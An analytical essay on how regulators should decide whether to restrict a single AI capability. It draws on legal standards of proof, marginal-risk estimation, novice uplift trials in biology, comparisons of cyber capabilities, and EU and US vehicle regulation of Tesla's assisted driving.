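A threshold of 4.8 percent is lower than any legal standard of proof. A legislature that wants a threshold this low has two options. It can put the burden on the developer and require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which at 95 percent confidence means showing that the probability that the capability is dangerous is below 5 percent. Or it can leave the burden on the regulator, under the ordinary standard, and change what the regulator has to prove from "this capability is dangerous" to "this capability carries a significant risk". The second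 option is less drastic, and American courts have experience with it.

These standards differ from the one a court applies when it reviews an agency's decision, though people often confuse them. The agency must find that the danger is, say, more likely than not. An American court then usually asks whether "substantial evidence" supports that finding, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept it. An agency that is 60 percent confident of the danger can therefore win before a judge who would have been only 40 percent confident. In this setting, "substantial evidence" mostly limits how far judges can second-guess the agency, even though it sounds like a high standard of proof.

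### Benzene: the regulator must show a significant risk

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had very little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow's researchers said the study did not prove a link.

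OSHA relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, it assumed that no dose was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. The new limit would have required about $266 million of equipment and $34 million a year in recurring costs, and reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. By that estimate, the recurring costs alone would be at least $100 million per death avoided. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate but did not produce one of its own.

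The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million presented a significant risk to health. Congress had put the burden of proof on industry in some other laws about toxic substances, but not in the law OSHA was applying.

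That burden is lighter than it sounds. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability, and it could lean towards overprotection when it interpreted the data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. It had to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk was significant, but it didn't have to be that sure somebody would die. An AI regulator under the same rule would have to show that a capability probably creates a serious risk of an attack, not that an attack will probably happen.

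The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because only two other justices joined the part about the burden. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA should lose, but thought it need not estimate the risk numerically if no known method could produce a reasonable figure. He also thought the costs had to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA because he thought Congress should have made the choice itself. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute.

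Stevens left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. In a later case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits that OSHA had set without such a comparison. In the formula's terms, OSHA must determine under American workplace law whether H is significant, and it considers B mainly by checking whether industry can bear the cost.

The significant-risk test also limits what OSHA can do when doctors are worried. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed mills was biologically active and unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers. But in 1985 the government found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

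Stevens had suggested a similar compromise in the benzene case. The agency could set a limit that the evidence supported and require monitoring below it, then tighten the limit if the monitoring found harm. An AI regulator that can't yet justify switching off a capability could similarly require the developer to log and report suspicious uses of it. Monitoring burdens users far less than losing the capability would, so the formula justifies it at a lower p.

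### Pfizer: precaution, but not on conjecture

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU's Council, which represents the member governments, banned it and three other antibiotics in animal feed. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, leaving them with fewer drugs that worked. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, notes that nobody had proved the link when the Council acted.

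The EU's own scientific committee had advised against the ban. Segnana recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm but where doctors did not yet use this class of antibiotics on people. The committee said it could not complete a risk assessment without data on how much resistance spread from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the Council went ahead with the ban.

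Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court, arguing that the authorities had to show that harm was probable and that nobody could ever prove a product had zero risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance agreed with Pfizer about zero risk but upheld the ban. The authorities had to show that they had done as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that there was a risk. They did not have to prove that the danger was real or how serious it was, but a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on conjecture that nobody had checked scientifically, was not enough.

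The authorities had to make a political decision about how much risk was too much. The Court of First Instance said they could consider how severe the harm would be, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. This is close to making the threshold depend on H. The court described antibiotic resistance as "virtually irreversible", which helped justify acting early even though people in Denmark hardly used the drugs in question. It considered the costs of the ban separately, when it asked whether the ban was disproportionate. The judgment doesn't set a numerical threshold or require authorities to announce one in advance, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an authority chose its threshold before or after it saw the evidence.

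The judges also limited their review to whether the authorities had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion, and they declined to choose between rival scientists. But they were strict about procedure. According to Segnana, an authority that rejects its experts' advice must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the advice.

The Council might well have lost under Stevens's rule, since its own experts thought the evidence was too weak. OSHA might have done better before the court in Luxembourg, but it would have had difficulty presenting its refusal to estimate the risk at low doses as a thorough assessment. For AI, the difference between the two standards matters most when there is some evidence but not much. A trial in which novices got somewhat further into a mock pumping station with a model's help would probably be enough for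 a European regulator to act on, but a theory that some future model might help them would not.

### Disputed probabilities and enormous harms

In the worked example, everybody accepted that p was 2 percent before the test. Real officials will disagree about that figure, but the disagreement matters less than it seems. With the same test and the same costs, a flag raises p above 4.8 percent for anyone who started above about 0.6 percent, and a pass lowers it below 4.8 percent for anyone who started below about 18 percent. An official who starts at 1 percent and another who starts at 15 percent should therefore make the same decision once they have the result.

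If no test is available, the official has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose that six experts put p at 1 percent and four put it at 20 percent, and the official trusts them all equally. The average is 8.6 percent, so under the formula the official turns the capability off. But if the law allows this only when p is more likely than not to be above 4.8 percent, as a rule modelled on the benzene case might, the capability stays on, because six of the ten experts put p below that. The average is the better guide to expected losses, but it lets a single high estimate decide the case. If nine experts say 0.5 percent and one says 50, the average is still above the threshold. The official therefore has good reason to demand evidence for each estimate before including it, as the Pfizer court did.

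Catastrophes make the formula even harder to apply. The $1 billion figure for H is an average, and it could mean that 99 out of 100 wrongful releases do $100 million of damage each and the other does about $90 billion. An official who leaves out that last case as too speculative gets a threshold of 33 percent instead of 4.8 percent. The threshold therefore depends largely on whether the official counts an event that nobody has seen. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line.

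They recommend adding a margin of safety to thresholds and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. That makes sense when the threshold comes from a capability test, which may miss things. It makes less sense to add a margin to the 4.8 percent figure, because H already includes the extreme cases and the margin would count them twice. An official can also imagine a disaster large enough to justify banning almost anything. The benefits can have extreme cases too, such as a biology tool that helps stop an epidemic, and an official who counts only one kind has decided the outcome before weighing the evidence.

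The formula also leaves out how developers respond to the threshold. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) examines this problem in law enforcement, where a lower standard of proof deters more people from harmful acts, but also from harmless ones. A very low threshold for AI might lead developers to build better safeguards, or to drop useful capabilities before anyone has tested them. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger.

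An enforcer who wants to catch more offenders can either look for more cases or accept weaker evidence in each. Kaplow shows that accepting weaker evidence produces more mistaken findings for the same number of correct ones, because the extra cases are those with the weakest evidence. Looking for more cases costs money, but the lesson carries over to AI, where a regulator with a generous testing budget can afford to keep a stricter standard of proof and so will switch off fewer safe capabilities.

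### What waiting is worth

So far the official has had to choose between leaving the capability on and turning it off, but often the official can also wait for a better test. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it is greatest when one of the choices is permanent.

In the same example, p is 2 percent before the test. Suppose the costs build up evenly over one year and the test takes three months. A developer that hosts the model can leave the capability on during the test and switch it off if the test flags it. The expected loss for the year is then about $11.7 million, compared with $20 million for releasing the capability without ever testing it. Keeping it off during the test would raise the expected loss to about $18.9 million, because the capability is probably safe.

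If the developer wants to publish the weights, it has to choose between publishing now, at an expected loss of $20 million, and waiting for the test result, at an expected loss of $18.9 million. Waiting is slightly better, but if the test took longer than about 14 weeks, publishing now would be cheaper. Published weights also stay in circulation for more than a year, and counting two years of harm and benefit would double the longest wait worth accepting.

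The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that harm builds up evenly. If the first misuse could do most of the damage, a hosted capability is hardly more reversible than a published one, and the developer should keep it off until the test is done.

Courts have disagreed about when an agency must wait for more evidence. OSHA's benzene rule also banned skin contact with the liquid, although studies conflicted on whether skin absorbs it. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the question. A federal appeals court held that OSHA had to get that information before forcing an established industry to change its methods. Stevens wrote that this holding may have been right in the peculiar circumstances of the case, but he did not decide the point.

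In the Pfizer case, the judges held that authorities may choose between waiting for more research and acting on what they know, depending on how much risk they consider acceptable. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) reports that its president refused to suspend the ban while Pfizer challenged it, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health. The final judgment came more than three years later.

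These rulings can be reconciled because the skin test was quick and could have settled the question, but research on antibiotic resistance might have taken years while the resistance spread. For the pump-controller tool, a larger trial with novices would probably take weeks. A regulator should run that trial before deciding whether to let the company publish the weights.

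## Estimating the risk that one capability adds

A larger trial would show whether the pump-controller tool helps novices get further into a mock pumping station. To weigh that help against the tool's benefits, the official needs to know how much extra damage real attackers would do with it, which is its marginal risk. Nobody can observe this directly, because the tool can't be on sale and off sale at the same time. The official has to estimate it from records of past attacks, laboratory tests and a guess about what attackers would do if the tool were unavailable.

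The usual procedure comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which sets out six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse, compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. The steps are to name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, gather evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

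*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea by comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, for cases where nobody can readily check either one's answers. Several AI companies have written marginal risk into their safety policies, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing tools.

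An official deciding about one capability also has to choose a baseline and estimate how many attackers would switch to another tool. The six steps leave both mostly implicit.

### Name the threat and count what already happens

"Cybersecurity" is too broad a threat to measure. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers often group together dangers that need separate analysis, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. For the pump-controller tool, a usable description of the threat might be "an inexperienced intruder exploits an unpatched flaw to take over the pumps at a small water utility". An attack on a large city by a foreign intelligence service would need a separate estimate, because the service already has skilled staff and might gain little from the tool.

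The next step is to estimate how much of this harm already happens. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe each type of attack with four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. According to their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they first estimate these numbers for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and only then estimate what AI changes.

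A capability can raise all four numbers, and the increases multiply. If each rises by 20 percent, the expected damage slightly more than doubles. Trials usually measure only the chance of success, so they could miss the main effect of a tool that leads many more people to try.

How much risk a frightening capability adds depends on existing risks and defences. People were making fake sexual images of real women with Photoshop long before the current AI models, and users of a single Telegram bot made more than 100,000. Kapoor and colleagues still found that open image models added considerable risk, because people without any skill could use them to depict a specific person, and plausible defences looked hard to put in place. They judged that automated tools for finding security flaws added little risk, because hackers had used such tools for years and defenders had better access to their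 own systems than attackers did. That judgment assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

### What to compare the capability with

A claim that a model "adds half a percentage point" to the success rate of attacks is meaningless unless it specifies a baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two options. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline the developers were using.

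The choice matters most when models arrive one after another. Suppose 2 percent of attacks succeed before any AI tool exists, and a regulator allows any release that raises this rate by no more than 1 percentage point. Three developers each release a model that raises it by half a point.

| Release | Attacks that succeed | Added since the last release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
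| Second | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

All three capabilities pass when measured against a post-AI baseline, even though together they add 1.5 points and the limit is 1. The third fails when measured against a pre-AI baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual build-up of risk "risk creep".

The third developer could fairly complain that it is taking the blame for two other companies' models. Blocking its release would prevent at most half a point of extra risk, and the other full point would remain. So the post-AI baseline is the better guide to a decision about one product, provided somebody also tracks the total. When the total passes the limit, the regulator should reconsider all three models, including the two it already allowed. It can't do much about models whose weights are already public, which is a reason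 to check the total before a developer publishes them.

Some companies also compare themselves with a particular rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this practice for GovAI, a research centre in London. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI, and at least six referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that their own safeguards protect the world less if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

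Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make this judgment reliably. It would have to assess a rival's model and safeguards from the outside, when companies struggle to assess their own. They add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The aviation comparison works for accidents, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its own users whatever other chatbots do. The comparison works less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker, unlike an air passenger, wants to cause harm and can pick the product with the weakest safeguards.

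Their example from asbestos law fits misuse better. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, though the five together caused the illness. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable. AI companies that sell the same dangerous capability could each offer the same defence.

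### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Uplift is the measured improvement in what people can do when they have a capability. The most convincing way to measure it is to give the capability to some people at random and withhold it from others. By early 2025 there was a clear reason to run such a trial in biology. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether the model would help a beginner do laboratory work.

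*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to attempt five tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no chatbots, and the researchers blocked the AI summaries in search engines.

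This design uses a pre-AI baseline, so it tests whether the models of mid-2025, taken together, helped novices. It can't show whether one more model would have added anything.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

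Given that interval, the trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help, but it does exclude very large effects. If AI had made these novices five times as likely to finish, a result like this would have been very unlikely. This matters because forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

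The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in completion from 18.8 percent to 40.4 percent, slightly more than double, and the interval doesn't exclude a ratio that large. Far fewer people finished than they expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI may give a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterward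 because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial also wasn't designed to measure some effects. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Trained biologists didn't take part, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university-level training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers.

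AI helps novices more with tasks at a computer than with work in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a range of biology tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The contrast with the laboratory trial is still large, and many people explained it by "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes only from practice.

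A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which is done on a computer and doesn't require manual skill. The original coding showed that 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many participants had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

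### How far Mythos Preview was ahead

Nobody has run a comparable trial that randomly assigns would-be hackers access to Mythos Preview, so the best public evidence about its added risk comes from comparing it with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index and plotted successive models against the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval from three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

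Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, so the jump in exploit-writing was real.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to estimate. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed in May 2026 was 262 percent above its 2025 level. The rise began when Anthropic gave selected firms access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme, and more searching finds more flaws whichever model is used. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access found a similar jump but has the same problem.

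The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data transfer software, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. It added almost nothing to the scanners they already had, though it might have looked superb compared with having no AI at all.

Measuring a model's lead in months also helps to estimate how long a restriction would be useful. If the trend continued, an ordinary new model would match Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits by about November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview's release in April. Keeping the skill from the public could prevent extra attacks only during those seven months, though that might be long enough for defenders to fix their most important software.

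One serious limitation of the index as evidence of risk is that it doesn't involve any attackers. A model can score well on a test and still be of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask, as the biology trial showed. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that if such skills became widely available, defenders would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. That seems likely, because a user has fewer chances to make mistakes when the model can write an exploit by itself.

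### Where the attackers go next

Disabling a capability removes less risk than its uplift suggests if some attackers then switch to another tool.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on small water utilities. Without the pump-controller tool 2 percent succeed, and with it 3 percent do. That is 30 successful attacks instead of 20, so the tool appears to add 10. Now the regulator disables it. Of the attackers, 60 percent move to a rival model, with which 2.8 percent of attempts succeed, and the other 40 percent go back to working without either. The rival's users succeed 16.8 times a year on average and the rest 8 times, which makes 24.8. Disabling the tool has prevented 5.2 successful attacks, not 10. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

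| Policy question | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| How much does this tool add, compared with having no such tool? | 10 |
| What would disabling this one product prevent? | 5.2 |
| What would disabling the rival as well prevent, on top of that? | 4.8 |
| What would disabling both prevent? | 10 |

An official deciding about this company's product should use 5.2, while a legislator considering a rule for every company should use 10. A company that cites 5.2 against an industry-wide rule is answering the wrong question, and so is a regulator that cites 10 to justify an order against a single firm. The same issue arose over Fable 5 in June 2026, when people claimed that other models could match it.

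The 60 percent is probably the hardest number to find, since researchers can't easily survey attackers. Switching would be complete if attackers knew that the rival model could help them, could switch with little trouble, and gained nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Disabling the tool could also increase successful attacks. If the rival had a 4 percent success rate, higher than the disabled tool's, and attackers hadn't noticed, pushing 60 percent of them towards it would cause two extra successful attacks a year.

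Honest users of the tool can also switch to the rival product. If most water utilities could find their flaws nearly as well with it, they would lose little when this tool was disabled. An official who discounts the tool's harm because attackers have alternatives, but doesn't discount its benefit when defenders have them too, will restrict too little.

The tool may also improve defences. Suppose that utilities use it to fix flaws, that this cuts each attack's chance of success by a fifth, and that they have no substitute for it. The 30 successful attacks expected with the tool available then fall to 24, compared with 24.8 if it is disabled. A restriction that seemed to prevent five attacks would now cause nearly one. This is why Kapoor and colleagues included a step on how defenders might respond. Utilities differ in how quickly they install repairs, though, and attacks may rise before they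 fall, so the official should estimate the first few months separately.

### Skills that need each other

The calculation so far has treated the tool as one skill, but a successful break-in usually takes at least two, because the attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it.

Suppose an unaided attacker finds a usable flaw in 10 percent of attempts and exploits it 20 percent of the time, so 2 percent of attempts succeed, as before. An AI system that helps find flaws raises the first figure to 15 percent, and another that helps exploit them raises the second to 40 percent.

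| Help available | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Finding flaws only | 30 |
| Writing exploits only | 40 |
| Both | 60 |

Help with finding flaws adds 10 successful attacks by itself and help with exploits adds 20, but together they add 40, so testing each skill alone misses a quarter of the added attacks. Removing the help with finding flaws from the full system prevents 20 attacks, and removing the help with exploits prevents 30. Those figures sum to 50, more than the 40 that the two skills add, because ten of the attacks require both skills and are counted under each removal.

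Murray and colleagues criticise current safety practice because it tends to test capabilities in isolation and ignore how they combine. The Shapley value, one mathematical method for dividing the 40 attacks between the two skills, averages each skill's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. It assigns 15 attacks to finding and 25 to exploits. This could help a court divide damages between two companies, but it doesn't predict what would happen if somebody switched one skill off.

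Under a rule that caps the risk each new capability adds, the same finished system can also pass or fail depending on the order in which the developer adds its capabilities. Suppose the cap is 25 extra successful attacks. If the developer releases exploit-writing first, it adds 20 attacks and flaw-finding then adds another 20, so both pass. If the developer releases flaw-finding first, it adds 10 and exploit-writing then adds 30, which exceeds the cap.

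When an official is deciding whether to restrict one capability, the sensible test is to estimate what would change if that capability were removed and the rest of the system kept running. The estimate applies only to that system, so the official has to redo it if the developer later adds a tool that runs exploits automatically, or if attackers combine the system with somebody else's model.

### State the range, and when it expires

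Because the estimate rests on so many assumptions, a single number can mislead. In the switching example, suppose the official thinks that between 30 and 90 percent of attackers would move to the rival, and that the rival's success rate is between 2.5 and 3 percent. Disabling the tool would then prevent from 1 to 8.5 successful attacks a year, and the official should report that range. The official could narrow it a great deal by testing the rival model and gathering some intelligence about attackers' habits, but another trial of the tool itself would help little.

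Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of attack. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probability of success. For the rest of the work, the team mainly used language models imitating experts. Its calculations suggested that AI had already raised the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, but the team advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet. Estimates of rare disasters have further statistical problems, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that no method can count a threat nobody has thought of.

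Estimates also go out of date, often before anyone reads them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in that field tested a model released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months. Randomised trials, the most reliable kind of evidence, therefore tend to describe the oldest models. Hong and colleagues published only six months after their trial ended, but the models most of their participants used were about a year and a half old by December 2026. The researchers also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

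A finding of no uplift usually goes out of date sooner than a finding of uplift. If novices gained nothing from a model in 2025, a better model may help them in 2026. If they did gain something, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much, though its marginal risk could be smaller if rival products offer the same help by then.

Judgments about the balance between attackers and defenders also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues published their low estimate for automated flaw-finding in February 2024, a little over two years before Mythos Preview. They said then that the estimate would change as models and defences improved.

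*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the training methods used after the initial stage, the model's architecture, the tools it can use or the way it is released. For example, if the company behind the pump-controller tool replaces the underlying model a month after the novice trial, the regulator's risk estimate is for a product that is no longer sold. The list covers the developer's own product well but leaves out changes elsewhere. The regulator should also update its estimate when a stronger rival appears or when defenders adopt a new protection.

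## How vehicle regulators remove a single driving feature

A carmaker can add or remove a driving feature overnight with a software update, and regulators then have to judge that feature while the rest of the car stays on the road. Tesla's supervised self-driving software is a good example because American and European regulators have both judged it, under laws that put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Tesla long sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

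### Two regulators, one piece of software

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for problems once the vehicles are on sale. No federal standard limits when a supervised system may change lanes or let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Tesla didn't need permission to release Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla can keep offering the feature unless NHTSA shows that it has a defect.

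In Europe a vehicle needs type approval, which means a national authority checks its design before anyone can sell it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their parts. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) couldn't get an ordinary approval because it breaks the existing rules for driver assistance. For example, it initiates lane changes in towns while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

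Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers new technology that the current rules don't allow. The maker has to explain how the technology ensures at least the same level of safety as the rules it wants to be exempt from, and present test results "proving" it. One country can then grant provisional approval for its own territory. Other countries may accept that approval while the European Commission and the member states decide whether to authorize the technology across the EU.

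RDW granted the provisional approval in April 2026, after testing the system for more than a year and a half. The EU-wide vote is due on December 15, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, once among the most vocal critics, now plans to vote yes. A rejection would end the approvals in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries, though under Article 39 as adopted, those approvals would remain valid for six more months.

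The European burden of proof has already changed Tesla's FSD. RDW first approved a version that let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, so it could go 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. France and Germany objected, and in November RDW approved a cut to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), without anyone having to show that the higher margin had caused a crash. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. American drivers could still choose a mode called "Mad Max" that sometimes drives far above the limit (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

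Doubts that would matter little in an American court can delay a European approval for months. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, did not dispute Tesla's claims about safety benefits and said its overall view of the system was positive. It still held back in June because it wasn't sure that drivers could regain control on a slippery road, when they would first have to grab a steering wheel that might already be turning. If Tesla's safety figures are right, delays like this allow crashes that the software would have prevented. American customers began using the software in 2020, more than five years before the Dutch approval.

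After one manufacturer's application wins EU-wide authorisation, the Commission must rewrite the general rules to allow the technology for all manufacturers, which Traficom expects to take about two years. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complains in its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a committee is therefore making a major policy decision behind closed doors. The complaint is fair, since Tesla's evidence is about Tesla's cars.

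### What the US government has to prove in court

NHTSA can order a carmaker to act on a defect, but if the company refuses, the government has to sue and prove its case from the beginning. The leading decision concerns General Motors, which had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a wheel that sometimes broke. The government gathered sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, or about one for every 1,900 wheels. General Motors said the owners had overloaded their trucks, often with heavy campers.

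In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the burden of proof on the government under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard, but made that burden much easier to meet. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a "significant number" of failures and doesn't have to explain them. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal use, which includes any carelessness the maker could have foreseen. To rebut that presumption, the maker has to prove that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen.

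The judges sent the case back for trial because some of the trucks had clearly carried too much weight. They also pointed to evidence that could help the government at that trial. A company lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and General Motors had put a plate on each truck giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated for 5,500 to 6,700 pounds.

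*United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes a "significant number" as any number that isn't trivial, even if it is a small share of the total. The government still lost that case, which concerned cars whose rear brakes allegedly locked too early. Any car can skid, so owners' reports of skidding didn't prove that the brakes were at fault. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the majority held that the government should have won without a trial. That case concerned steering parts that broke in Cadillacs, and a broken steering part is much easier to recognise as a failure.

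Even with the presumption, the process can be slow. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained about the truck wheels in 1968, and seven years later the courts still hadn't decided whether they were defective. In 1974 Congress let the agency order a provisional warning to owners while a case was pending, which changed the default but not the burden of proof.

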